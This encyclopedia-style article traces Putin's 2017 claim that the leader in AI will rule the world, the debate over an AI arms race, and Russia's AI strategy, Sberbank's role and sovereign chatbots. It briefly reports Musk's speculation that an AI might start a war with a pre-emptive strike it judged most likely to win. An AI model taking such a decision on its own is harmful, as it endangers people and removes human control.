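# Vladimir Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world

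## The September 2017 remark and how the world took it

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told schoolchildren that whoever takes the lead in artificial intelligence (AI) "will become the ruler of the world". He was speaking at a televised open lesson in Yaroslavl, north-east of Moscow. Journalists, officials and researchers have quoted the sentence ever since, often as evidence of an AI arms race in which states compete for superiority in AI as they once did for nuclear weapons. Putin restated the claim in 2019, saying that whoever secured a monopoly in AI would rule the world. He revised it in November 2026.

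Putin was born in 1952 in Leningrad, now St Petersburg. He was an officer in the KGB, the Soviet security service, and worked in the St Petersburg city government in the 1990s. He became director of the FSB, the KGB's main domestic successor, in July 1998, prime minister in August 1999, and acting president on the last day of that year. He has been president since, except from 2008 to 2012, when he was prime minister again under Dmitry Medvedev.

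Putin now gives his main speech on AI at AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow. It is hosted by Sberbank (Sber), Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled and headed by Herman Gref. Sber also develops AI models, including GigaChat. The Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) reports that Gref accompanied Putin round an exhibition with a GigaChat stand before that year's main session. The main policy document is the national AI strategy, which Putin approved by decree in October 2019 and revised in February 2024. He also issues presidential instructions, which are numbered lists of orders to the government and other bodies, often after a speech or meeting.

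Much of this policy concerns foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the best known. The Russian government calls a foundation model sovereign if developers built and trained it in Russia and control it from there. Putin wants such models because "we cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems", as World Nuclear News quotes him in *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin*. Training and running these models takes computing power, meaning chips and data centres. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

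### What Putin told the students

Russia had no national AI strategy in September 2017. On the morning of 1 September, the Day of Knowledge, when Russian schools go back, the state news agency TASS announced that the president would travel to Yaroslavl for an all-Russia open class. Senior pupils had gathered there to choose their occupations, at an event then in its fifth year, and some were signing their first contracts with companies. AI was not the theme of the day. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gave the expected online audience as more than a million schoolchildren. *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017), a report by the state-funded broadcaster RT, put the length of the class at 45 minutes and the number of schools at 16,000.

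Putin's opening remarks, which the Kremlin published in English, do not mention AI. The pupils had watched films about nuclear icebreakers, a launch centre for super-heavy rockets and telemedicine. He singled out space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science as fields for their careers, and added medicine and education at the end. He dwelt on competition, which he called "always strong and even fierce". He told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia and some had more effective technology and administration, so Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He distinguished competitors from enemies, whom he considered too sad a subject for a holiday.

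Putin spoke about AI in another part of the lesson, and readers abroad learned of his remarks from RT and from AP's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017). In RT's translation he began by calling AI the future of all humankind as well as of Russia. He thought it brought "colossal opportunities" and threats that were hard to predict. He then spoke the well-known line, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

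Putin also said it would be "strongly undesirable", in AP's version, for anyone to win a monopoly in AI. In a different translation carried by Gant News, he hoped to keep the field out of any particular "pair of hands". He said that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already shared its nuclear technology. The agency text, which SBS News ran in Australia as *Putin: Leader in AI will rule world* (2017), ends with his prediction that drones would fight future wars, and that a side that lost its drones to the enemy's would have "no other choice but to surrender".

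The quotation site Quotewise gives the sentence in Russian as «Тот, кто станет лидером в этой сфере, станет властелином мира». *Vlastelin* is a grand word, closer to "lord" or "master" than to any political office (the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings* uses it), so the line is slightly more theatrical than "ruler" suggests. Neither RT nor the agency text includes the question he was answering, which is unfortunate because a reply about careers in computing would carry less weight than one about defence.

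### Forecast, warning or plan

People have taken the passage as a forecast about power, as a warning against monopoly and as a statement of what Russia intends.

Read literally, Putin's famous sentence is a forecast. He said "whoever", named no country, and treated ruling the world as the effect of leading in AI. His drone prediction is also part of the forecast, and it is the only part where he described a mechanism: machines fight, one side runs out of them, and its people have nothing left to resist with. He gave no date, and he did not say how large a lead would be enough or what ruling the world would consist of.

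History offers some support for this kind of claim. Industrial technology helped Europeans to occupy or control more than 80 percent of the world's land by 1914. But they were divided into rival empires, none of which ruled the rest. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than a specific weapon. If he is right, a sole ruler is less likely than Putin's sentence implies, because a technology with so many uses is hard for one country to keep to itself.

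The case for reading the remark as a warning rests on what Putin added about monopoly. Three days after the lesson, David Meyer objected in Fortune that "more excitable outlets" had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world (*Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). He compared it instead to the fears of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who both worried that a superintelligent AI might arrive so suddenly that its builder would leave every competitor behind.

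Meyer was right about the monopoly. Putin's two sentences form one thought, because if the leader in AI rules the world, it makes sense to want no sole leader. The link to superintelligence is looser, since Putin doesn't mention machines that outthink people in any of the reports. His remedy is also odd for a man worried about monopoly. He proposed no treaty or common institution, and promised only that Russia would share its technology if it won. The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Russia sells reactors abroad but keeps its warheads. Engadget's *Putin says the country that perfects AI will be 'ruler of the world'* (2017) took the promise "with a grain of salt" for much the same reason, expecting Russia to guard its security-related AI secrets.

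The third reading went straight into headlines such as VOA's *Russia Sees Artificial Intelligence as Key to World Domination* (2017). But the passage contains no programme, budget or deadline, and Putin spoke of Russian leadership conditionally. His opening remarks do show an intention to compete, and the armed forces already had plans to use AI. According to EWDN's *Putin to Russian students*, the Defence Ministry had announced in April 2017 that the army would receive AI-powered robotic units by 2025. At the time, people still operated its robots and drones remotely.

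Russia had limited resources for AI. The Wilson Quarterly's *Russia Tries to Get Smart about Artificial Intelligence* (2018) put the country's market for AI and machine learning at under $12 million in 2017, compared with roughly $7.4 billion that the Pentagon budgeted that year for AI and related fields such as cloud computing. The essay quotes Samuel Bendett of the American Foreign Policy Council, who saw Putin's urgings as "a recognition of Russia's current place" in the race and of the need to gather resources for it. Putin's address to parliament in March 2018 fits that view. He told lawmakers that those who failed to ride the technological wave would drown in it, which suggests he feared being late. GZERO Media went further and thought Putin likely knew, when he addressed the students, that he would not be the one to rule the world. *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?*, in the RUSI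 Journal, also held that Russia's aspirations might exceed its ability.

Bernard Marr, writing for LSE Business Review, suggested a gentler interpretation, that Putin might have meant AI's benefits to business and society and the new commercial leaders it would create. Marr concluded that Putin most likely meant both this and rivalry between nations. Putin's phrase "colossal opportunities" fits the gentler interpretation, though his comments about monopoly and drones fit it less well. On the whole, the passage reads best as a forecast and a warning from a president who wanted Russia near the front and had reason to think it was behind.

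### Musk's posts and the first policy papers

Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, answered on Twitter on 4 September. He named China and Russia, said "all countries" with strong computer science would soon join them, and wrote, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." In a follow-up, he speculated that an AI, rather than a human leader, might start the war by launching a pre-emptive strike if it calculated that striking first was the most likely way to win. Engadget pointed out that this assumes governments would hand such decisions to AI.

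Musk had taken up the subject before Putin's remark. EWDN reported that in August he and more than a hundred other technology leaders had called on the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. His posts changed how people received Putin's remark, which was about who would win. Many reports from that week quoted it alongside Musk's statement about what the contest might do to everyone.

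CNN's opinion piece *Putin and Musk are right* (5 September 2017) agreed with both men. Its author, who had written a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, expected AI to transform military technology as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons had. He thought no head of state had put the matter so frankly before, and that security leaders in the United States and China increasingly shared Putin's view. When asked about Putin's remark at a BBC event in January 2018, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said he was "very concerned" and that the Russian and Chinese leaders had both recognised the military value of AI.

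Scholars began citing the remark within months. Horowitz opened his article with it and credited Putin with bringing AI from the laboratories of Silicon Valley and "the basement of the Pentagon" to the forefront of international politics. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of human-level AI, treated the remark as typical of a growing "arms race" rhetoric that went against expert advice. It also misquoted him, using "leader in the world" instead of "ruler". The remark was widely quoted by 2024, when *Taxonomy to Regulation*, a paper on the European Union's AI law, noted its "constant publicity" and used it to introduce a discussion of autonomous weapons.

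### Whether talk of a race makes a race

Some researchers think that remarks like Putin's do harm whether or not they are true. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. The risks they listed included incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict.

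If officials in one country come to believe that the leader in AI will rule everyone else, they find second place intolerable, so they spend more, see testing as a waste of time, and regard sharing research as helping the enemy. Officials in other countries see this and do the same, which the first group takes as proof that it was right. This cycle can start even if the claim is false, because people only have to believe it. Political scientists call the general pattern a security dilemma: steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and their responses leave everybody worse off. *Taxonomy to Regulation* applies the term to AI and argues that it fits even if "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition.

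*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a study of ethical guidelines for AI, argues that constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe makes the fear of falling behind a motive for research. It adds that a race, whether "a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how, since 2022, officials and AI companies have also used the image of an arms race to resist regulation at home, above all in the United States but also in China. The paper calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice".

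The reply to critics of the race narrative is that the competition existed independently of Putin's remark. In July 2017, some weeks before the lesson in Yaroslavl, China had published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Pentagon was already spending billions, and TechNewsWorld (2017) reported in its coverage of the speech that both Washington and Beijing saw AI as a key to future armed conflict. The critics concede much of this. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* found that in practice a race "has long since established itself".

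These dates show that Putin did not start the competition. Whether he sped it up is much harder to establish, because an official who quotes him to justify a budget may have wanted the budget anyway. He does seem to have given people who already believed in a race their best line. The dispute has since moved on to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) still weigh the perception of a race against the reality, and speed against caution. They argue that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly, and one alternative they raise is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses how governments might avert a race to AI that surpasses people altogether.

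### The quotation today

If the critics are right about rhetoric, it matters which part of the passage people repeat. The sentence about ruling the world encourages a race, while the sentences about monopoly and sharing, at least on their face, discourage one. Several news reports from September 2017 included both parts. The omission of the second part is more obvious in later quotations, from the opening of Horowitz's article to the technology site TechRadar's July 2026 piece, *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*.

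| Where the passage appears | Opportunities and threats | Ruler of the world | Against monopoly | Promise to share | Drone wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT, 2017 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SBS News, 2017 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gant News, 2017 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Engadget, 2017 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meyer, 2017 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Horowitz, opening, 2018 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
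| TechRadar, 2026 | yes | yes | no | no | no |

TechRadar kept the sentence about threats and added that no single country could yet dominate through AI. Others have changed Putin's words. The Sunday Guardian's *AI race in the Trump era is all about markets and ideologies*, a column from Donald Trump's second term, cites a "dictum" by Putin that "whoever rules AI shall rule the world" and presents it as a guide to great-power politics in this century. This version turns the prediction into a maxim and replaces the original "leader", who might lead by research or by industry, with someone who rules AI.

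Russian media have been no more careful. On 26 November 2026 the news site Infox.ru ran the headline *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро [sic] — Путин* (2026), "The country that leads in AI will become ruler of the world — Putin". It reported that Putin had repeated the warning at AI Journey that day and reminded his audience that he first gave it ten years ago. The business outlet RBC gave the same speech the opposite headline, *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), "Putin has revised his words about the 'ruler of the world' in AI", because he had also told the conference that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority.

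## The first national strategy, Sberbank and AI ethics, 2019 to 2021

Putin returned to the idea on 30 May 2019, at a meeting on AI in Moscow's School 21, a training centre for IT specialists that the state had set up with Sberbank. This time, in TASS's English version, he said that if someone could have a monopoly in AI, "they will rule the world". Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) has nearly the same sentence, with "he" in place of "they".

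In 2017 Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, and separately hoped that nobody would gain a monopoly. In 2019 he made monopoly the condition for ruling the world, which is easier to defend because a monopolist has no serious rivals, while a leader may have several close behind. If one country led for decades but others kept up well enough to act independently, the 2017 claim would be false, but the 2019 claim could still be true.

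His explanation also changed. In 2017 he had talked about drones, but now he said that AI allowed quick decisions based on huge amounts of information, which gave "tremendous advantages in quality and effectiveness". He had once promised to share Russian know-how, but now called for "technological sovereignty", which he thought the economy and the country's defence depended on. He still wanted scientists from around the world to come and work on hard problems in Russia.

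Putin asked for much more money for AI research. Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov said a federal AI project might cost about $1.3 billion over six years, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019).

### The decree of October 2019

Putin approved the national AI strategy by decree on 10 October 2019, about four months later than observers had expected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019).

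The decree defines AI as a set of technologies that can simulate human cognitive functions, including learning by themselves and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. The technologies must achieve results on specific tasks at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. This definition is broad enough to include a good speech recogniser, but the strategy also covers artificial general intelligence, which Russian officials call strong AI. Basic research was meant to work towards strong AI, and one suggested topic was how bee swarms and anthills make decisions.

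Everyone who carries out the strategy must follow seven principles. They must protect human rights, including the right to work, and may not use AI to deliberately harm people or companies. Users should be able to understand how a system reaches its results. Officials should adapt existing programmes before creating new ones (the decree's term is "reasonable thrift"), keep research close to industry, and protect competition between Russian firms. They should also pursue technological sovereignty, which here means using mostly Russian AI.

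The strategy also expresses Putin's worry about monopoly, in drier language. It describes a few leading players trying to secure their dominance of the world market by raising barriers against everyone else, and it predicts that Russia will fall behind without competitive AI. Its stated aim was for Russia to enter "the group of world leaders", which is far more modest than ruling the world and a better guide than Putin's claim to what the government was trying to do.

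Most of the goals for 2024 had no numbers. The decree called for "significant" increases in Russian scientists' AI papers and citations, and in the number of people with AI skills. Almost any rise would meet these goals, and the government was left to choose target values later. One goal was easier to test, because it required Russia to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world by 2024. Russia missed it, and its AI developers still relied on foreign chips that year. This is a poor sign for the 2030 goals of selling Russian processors abroad and using them in specialised data centres at home. Russia is also meant to have leading university programmes in AI and no shortage of specialists by 2030.

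A government commission on digital development was to coordinate the work of ministries, regions and state companies, and a new association was to do the same for business and science. The decree did not specify the amount of funding, which was to come from the federal budget, state companies and private investors. The president was supposed to amend the strategy every three years, but the February 2024 revision came after more than four.

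The decree gave the government until mid-December 2019 to approve the federal project, the strategy's spending programme, but the government did not approve the final version until early December 2020. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, put the budget at 36.3 billion rubles for 2021 to 2024, or roughly half a billion dollars. The planners wanted at least six research centres, grants for 569 small businesses, 111 technical standards, and 115 hackathons with 21,500 participants. They also set aside 300 million rubles for a campaign meant to reach 32 million people and raise confidence in AI.

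The government met its target for research centres. Skoltech (2023), one of the host institutions, lists six of them, and ITMO University, another host, reports that they had raised 2.5 billion rubles in private investment. According to the Ministry of Digital Development of Tatarstan, the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, told Putin in July 2023 that student numbers were rising and that 3,000 people were already on AI programmes. These figures, like the count of 115 hackathons, measure effort and don't show whether Russia was getting closer to the leading countries in AI.

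### Why a bank

The decree does not mention Sberbank, and Gref's role in drafting it is poorly documented, but the bank's role in what followed is much clearer. Sberbank wrote the first draft of the federal project, and its AI competence centre developed the final one. Gref and Reshetnikov became co-chairmen of a subcommittee on AI, which the economy ministry announced in a notice that CSET translated as *Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The bank later worked with HSE University in Moscow on a forecasting study for the state's AI research programme. Sberbank employees also contribute to the academic literature on Russian AI law. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, who all work at the bank, analyse the country's approach to regulation in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (2025).

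The simplest explanation is money. Gref said in November 2021 that AI would bring the bank 100 to 200 billion rubles in profit that year, according to CNA's *Highlights of Issue 27* (2021). That is about three to five times the federal project's four-year budget. The estimate is the bank's own and may be generous, but even a quarter of the lower figure would exceed what the project could spend in a year. Sberbank also had supercomputers, a ranking of Russian-language models that it ran with Huawei and HSE, and a robot, built with Microsoft, that carried sacks of money. There was a decent case for the arrangement, since Sberbank could start building while a ministry was still waiting for its budget, and Putin could expect a state-controlled bank to follow his priorities.

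The case against Sberbank's role is that it sells AI while helping to plan the spending and shape the rules in the same market, although one of the strategy's principles is fair competition between Russian firms. A bank also has more reason to pay for products than for basic research, and Russian experts cited by CNA in 2020 thought the country did too little AI research.

Putin's visit to Sberbank's headquarters in November 2025 shows the difficulty. Before speaking at that year's AI Journey, he spent an hour and a half there being briefed on AI, his spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025). The briefing compared AI development across the world and covered the progress of Russia's main makers of generative AI, Sberbank and Yandex, so Putin heard about both rivals at the offices of one of them. He then toured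 an exhibition where Sberbank's humanoid robot, Green, danced for him, according to TASS's *Putin delivering speech at international AI conference in Moscow*. Peskov said the next day that Putin does not use AI in his own work (TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*), which presumably makes him more dependent on what others choose to show him.

Sberbank does not always get its way. Its first draft of the federal project proposed 120 billion rubles, and the government approved less than a third of that. Ani Aslanyan, who runs a Telegram channel on the digital economy, attributed the cut to the pandemic. In December 2020 Putin publicly told Gref that Sber was "a bank in the first place" and had to meet the central bank's requirements. It is reasonable for a state with little money to spend on AI to rely on a rich company it already controls. But somebody independent has to check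 the company's advice, and it is hard to see who was doing that.

### Three speeches at AI Journey

Putin's first AI Journey speech, on 9 November 2019, was similar to the strategy he had just signed. He said that Russia should and could become "one of the global leaders" in AI, and called this a question of the country's place in the world, as TASS reported. He wanted universities to train many more programmers, mathematicians and computer linguists. He also suggested that companies and professionals draw up moral rules for how people and AI interact (TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*).

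In the second speech, on 4 December 2020, Putin said that many people had thought AI projects "nearly fantastic" a year earlier, but that algorithms had since been helping doctors diagnose COVID-19. He expected 10 percent of Russia's medical institutions to use the technology in 2021. He asked the government for bills on experimental legal regimes for AI and, by the end of March, a bill giving developers access to large datasets, including the state's.

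He also warned that countries had "slept through a technological breakthrough" and been swept off the historical stage. This restates the 2017 remark from the point of view of the countries that lose. It is probably the better argument for spending money, because it depends only on the possibility of falling badly behind, not on the leader ruling the world.

A virtual assistant called Afina asked Putin whether AI could become president, and the question drew more attention than any other part of the event. "I hope not. At any rate, not yet," Putin answered, according to Interfax's *Putin explains why AI cannot yet run country* (2020). He said AI had no heart, soul, compassion or conscience. A president, he said, must consider history, culture and what citizens expect, so he sometimes has to make decisions that look irrational, for instance on pensions or health care. When a Swiss scientist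 compared AI systems to young children who gradually learn more, Putin replied that children can't be elected president either.

Putin's comparison with children holds only until the machines mature, which he allowed for with his "not yet" and a closing "we shall see". His point about conscience is meant to be more lasting, though a system that had learned enough about Russian history and public opinion might make the same "irrational" decision on pensions as he would. It would still lack a mandate from voters, which he mentioned only in passing. Gref, the head of Russia's leading AI company, later told TASS that GPT-3, a language model made by the American company OpenAI, had written the question (*Artificial intelligence generates question to Putin regarding AI becoming president*). He called GPT-3 the most advanced neural network in the world.

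In the third speech, on 12 November 2021, Putin talked more about people than about power. He said that the winners of global competition were those who made better use of technology "in the interests of people and their prosperity". He wanted research on strong AI to include the humanities. He called the government's progress on tax incentives and help for companies unacceptably slow. He again criticised monopoly, this time of data, which he said would limit free competition and economic development. He wanted the state to store citizens' biometric data in encrypted form and let banks and other organisations use it.

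### Moscow's five-year experiment

Moscow already had a special law for such tests. Two members of parliament, Alexander Zhukov and Irina Belykh, had proposed it in February 2020, according to Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020). The law created an experimental legal regime in the city from 1 July 2020 to 1 July 2025. Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020) quotes the law's definition of AI, which closely follows the one in the decree.

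Companies in the experiment could test AI technologies in real conditions where existing legislation had no rules for them, according to *Future AI regulation in Russia* by the law firm Gowling WLG. The law was only a framework, and the lawyer Maxim Ali expected the city government to set much of the detail through by-laws, including the rules for particular technologies (Maxima Legal's *Maxim Ali has commented on an experimental law for artificial intelligence*).

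At first, participants in the experiment could process anonymised personal data but could not pass it to anyone outside. A later amendment let Moscow operators send anonymised data, including images of faces, to a regional information system, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. Olifirenko (2025), in a legal analysis of these rules, notes that the law explicitly permits the transfer of facial images and voice recordings without the person's consent. Deleting names from such data does little to make it anonymous, because a face or voice can still identify someone.

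The experiment's results are hard to separate from what Moscow was doing anyway. The city's best-known AI project had processed more than 500,000 CT scans for signs of COVID-19 by November 2020, but it was part of a medical trial that began in late 2019, before the law existed. The experiment's clearest effect was on legislation. Problems with the Moscow law led to a broader one, No. 258-FZ, which Gowling WLG expected to take effect in 2021, long before the five-year experiment could produce much evidence. Belikova, in *Experimental Legal Framework of Artificial Intelligence in Russia (the Example of Moscow)*, concludes that citizens' worries and prejudices cancelled out much of AI's benefit. The experiment's looser rules on faces and voices seem unlikely to have eased those worries.

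### The Code of Ethics

The moral rules that Putin had suggested in 2019 took two years to appear. In December 2020 he called for a code of ethics for AI and wanted professionals and business to help shape it. The AI Alliance, an association of companies that includes Sberbank and Yandex, wrote the code with the economy ministry and the government's Analytical Center. According to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, the first organisations signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021, including Sberbank, Yandex, VK, Gazprom Neft, the nuclear company Rosatom and the telecoms firm Rostelecom. The heads of several universities also signed. Putin's documented role was to propose the code and say who should take part; he is not reported to have written or signed it.

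The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) covers only civilian AI, so it excludes the drones of Putin's 2017 forecast. Signatories agree to keep people responsible for what their systems do and never to hand a moral choice to a machine. They should check their data and algorithms for discrimination. When AI affects users' rights or critical parts of their lives, signatories should tell them they are dealing with AI and let them end the conversation. Unlike rivals in a race, developers should also warn one another about critical vulnerabilities, under a heading that puts the development of AI above the interests of competition.

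One clause of the code covers strong AI and recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and uses its new abilities to improve further. The code encourages developers to work together to prevent the dangers, and puts the use of strong AI under state control. This is surprisingly far-sighted for a voluntary document from 2021, but the code does not explain how the state would exercise that control or what would happen if several states had strong AI at once.

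Joining is voluntary and the code contains no penalties. Each signatory should name an ethics officer within two months if it can, and a commission keeps the register of members and considers applications. Membership "may be taken into account" when companies seek support, which is a mild incentive to join. The AI Alliance, whose companies helped to write the code, also runs the commission's secretariat. In *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021), RUSSOFT, the Russian software industry's association, expected at least a hundred companies to join by the end of that year. On the code's website, the AI Alliance has since announced foreign signatories and a memorandum on AI ethics with Iran.

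## Sanctions, Western models and Russian-made AI, 2022 to 2025

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Western governments responded with sanctions on the chips that Russian AI developers needed. The most important were graphics processors from the American company Nvidia, which perform the many simultaneous calculations needed to train a large model. Nvidia's A100 and its successors have been under embargo since 2022, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Thousands of IT workers also fled Russia to avoid mobilisation, The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI* (2023) reported. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reported that sanctions had cut cooperation with the leading Western centres of AI research.

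Putin kept saying that Russia should be ahead in AI, but from 2022 his policy had the more modest aim of keeping AI working in Russia whatever foreign governments and companies decided.

In his AI Journey speech of 24 November 2022, Putin called competition between states "simply fierce" and said that Russia's place in the world, its sovereignty and its security depended on its results in AI, TASS reported. This was a more modest version of his 2017 claim, with independence as the aim instead of world rule. He thought Russia was a step ahead of some countries in several areas and had to catch up in others. His goal for the decade was mass adoption of AI in every industry, in social services and in public administration (TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade*). Interfax's *Putin calls for developing mechanisms to support domestic cloud technologies* (2022) reported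 that he also asked for "sovereign cloud technologies", meaning Russian platforms where companies and citizens could store data and run programs.

In January 2023, presidential instructions from that conference gave the government until 15 April to make the use of modern technologies, including AI, a condition for federal subsidies. According to bne IntelliNews, the condition never came into force. This may not matter much, because firms would have bought AI to qualify for the money whether or not they had a use for it.

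### The argument of November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days after the 2022 speech, and by the next AI Journey conference, on 24 November 2023, chatbots were Putin's main subject. According to AP, he argued that many AI systems learn from Western data because they were built for the Western market, and so reflect "norms of behavior, public policy to which we object". Given a creative task, he said, such a system may draw only on English-language material, and its answer can suggest that Russian science, music and literature "simply do not exist". Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* paraphrases him as saying that the same could happen to other cultures. He concluded that foreign dominance of the technology in Russia was "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", and that Russian developers should base their own models on traditional values and the languages of Russia's peoples.

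A biased chatbot is a danger to a country only if many people believe it. Putin said in 2025 that language models could influence people's worldviews and shape the "semantic space of entire countries" (TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*).

The argument also combines two separate complaints, that models contain too little information about Russia and that they reflect the wrong values. A developer can address the first by adding Russian books and newspapers to the training data, and a Russian company can do this with anybody's open model. More data may not resolve the second, because people disagree about which values are right and somebody has to choose. Only the second complaint is a strong argument for Russian control, but it also invites censorship.

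### Whose models leave Russia out

Research supports the first step of Putin's argument. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) compared the moral judgements in a range of models' descriptions of prominent political figures, written in the six official languages of the United Nations. The judgements differed between models from different regions, and between one model's answers in different languages. The paper concluded that a model's ideological stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview. But it also found large differences among American models, so the idea of a single set of "Western standards" is too simple.

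The complaint that Western models lack Russian culture is much weaker, since ChatGPT could discuss Tolstoy in Russian in 2023. When researchers measured how often models stayed silent on political subjects, they found that Russian models did so unusually often.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, studied 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. They used the prompt "Tell me about [Person X]" for 2,371 political figures in the same six languages and collected 156,486 responses. Another model compared each response with the person's Wikipedia page and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Only 3.3 percent of all responses were refusals, but Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, most often for people born in Russia. Both sometimes returned the same stock text to different questions,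 which suggests a separate filter rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former American president's son, YandexGPT pointed the user to a search page.

The study is limited because it used versions from around the end of 2024, including one "Lite" model, and because a model can correctly refuse when it lacks the information to answer. Google's Gemini also refused often with its normal safety filters on, especially about people from the United States and other developed countries. Still, a Russian who asked about a Russian politician was more likely to get no answer from a Russian model than from most foreign ones, much like the cancellation Putin had complained of.

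Besides refusing to answer, a chatbot can endorse propaganda. For a study that the research group Policy Genome published in January 2026, a researcher asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, including whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Euronews (2026) reported that Alice, Yandex's assistant, censored itself. In an account published by the Kyiv Independent, the researcher found that Alice endorsed Kremlin claims about the war and called the assistant a "cognitive weapon". The researcher asked only seven questions and chose them to catch propaganda, so the results are weak evidence of how Alice handles other subjects.

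GigaChat may be milder. *Iva's Shortform* describes a test that put 21 politically sensitive questions to GigaChat 3 in both Russian and English, and found a pro-Russian bias in three of the Russian answers and none of the English ones. The same kind of test on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found that 19 of 21 answers favoured the Chinese Communist Party. This was a quick check with another AI model as the judge, but the GigaChat result fits the complaints of Russian politicians such as Dmitry Medvedev, who have called the country's models too liberal and not patriotic enough, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*.

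In April 2026 Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister of digital development, said that AI should have censorship mechanisms for questions and answers. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* predicts that developers will censor more than the law requires, to be safe.

Noels and colleagues do share Putin's opposition to monopoly. They recommend models from more regions and with more varied outlooks, and think investment in home-grown systems could help. They also want the models to be open and transparent, so that users can find out what is missing. Putin's remedy of Russian-made models offers Russians an alternative to Western bias, but they can check those models for Russian bias only if they can also use foreign ones.

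### The double and the 2030 targets

On 14 December 2023, three weeks after the speech, a student at St Petersburg State University appeared on Putin's annual call-in show with an AI-generated version of Putin's face and voice. The student asked whether Putin had many doubles and what he thought of the dangers of AI. Putin replied that only one person should look like him and speak with his voice, and that he would be that person.

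Putin revised Russia's 2019 national AI strategy by decree on 15 February 2024. The amendments run to about 40 pages, according to TASS. DataGuidance's *Russia* lists new definitions, including one for large generative models. According to the revised strategy, "unfriendly" countries are restricting access to AI. TASS reported that the strategy's list of new challenges for the country includes shortages of computing power, skilled people and Russian-made AI. The strategy also sets numerical targets, measured from a 2022 baseline.

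| Measure | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer capacity for AI | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
| University graduates in AI each year | 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Annual volume of AI services | 12 billion rubles | 60 billion rubles |
| Public trust in AI | 55 percent | 80 percent |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. To meet the target in the first row, Russia would need nearly fourteen times as much computing power in eight years, while under an embargo on the best chips. The target for graduates looks easier because the state can open university places on its own, though it cannot make graduates stay in the country.

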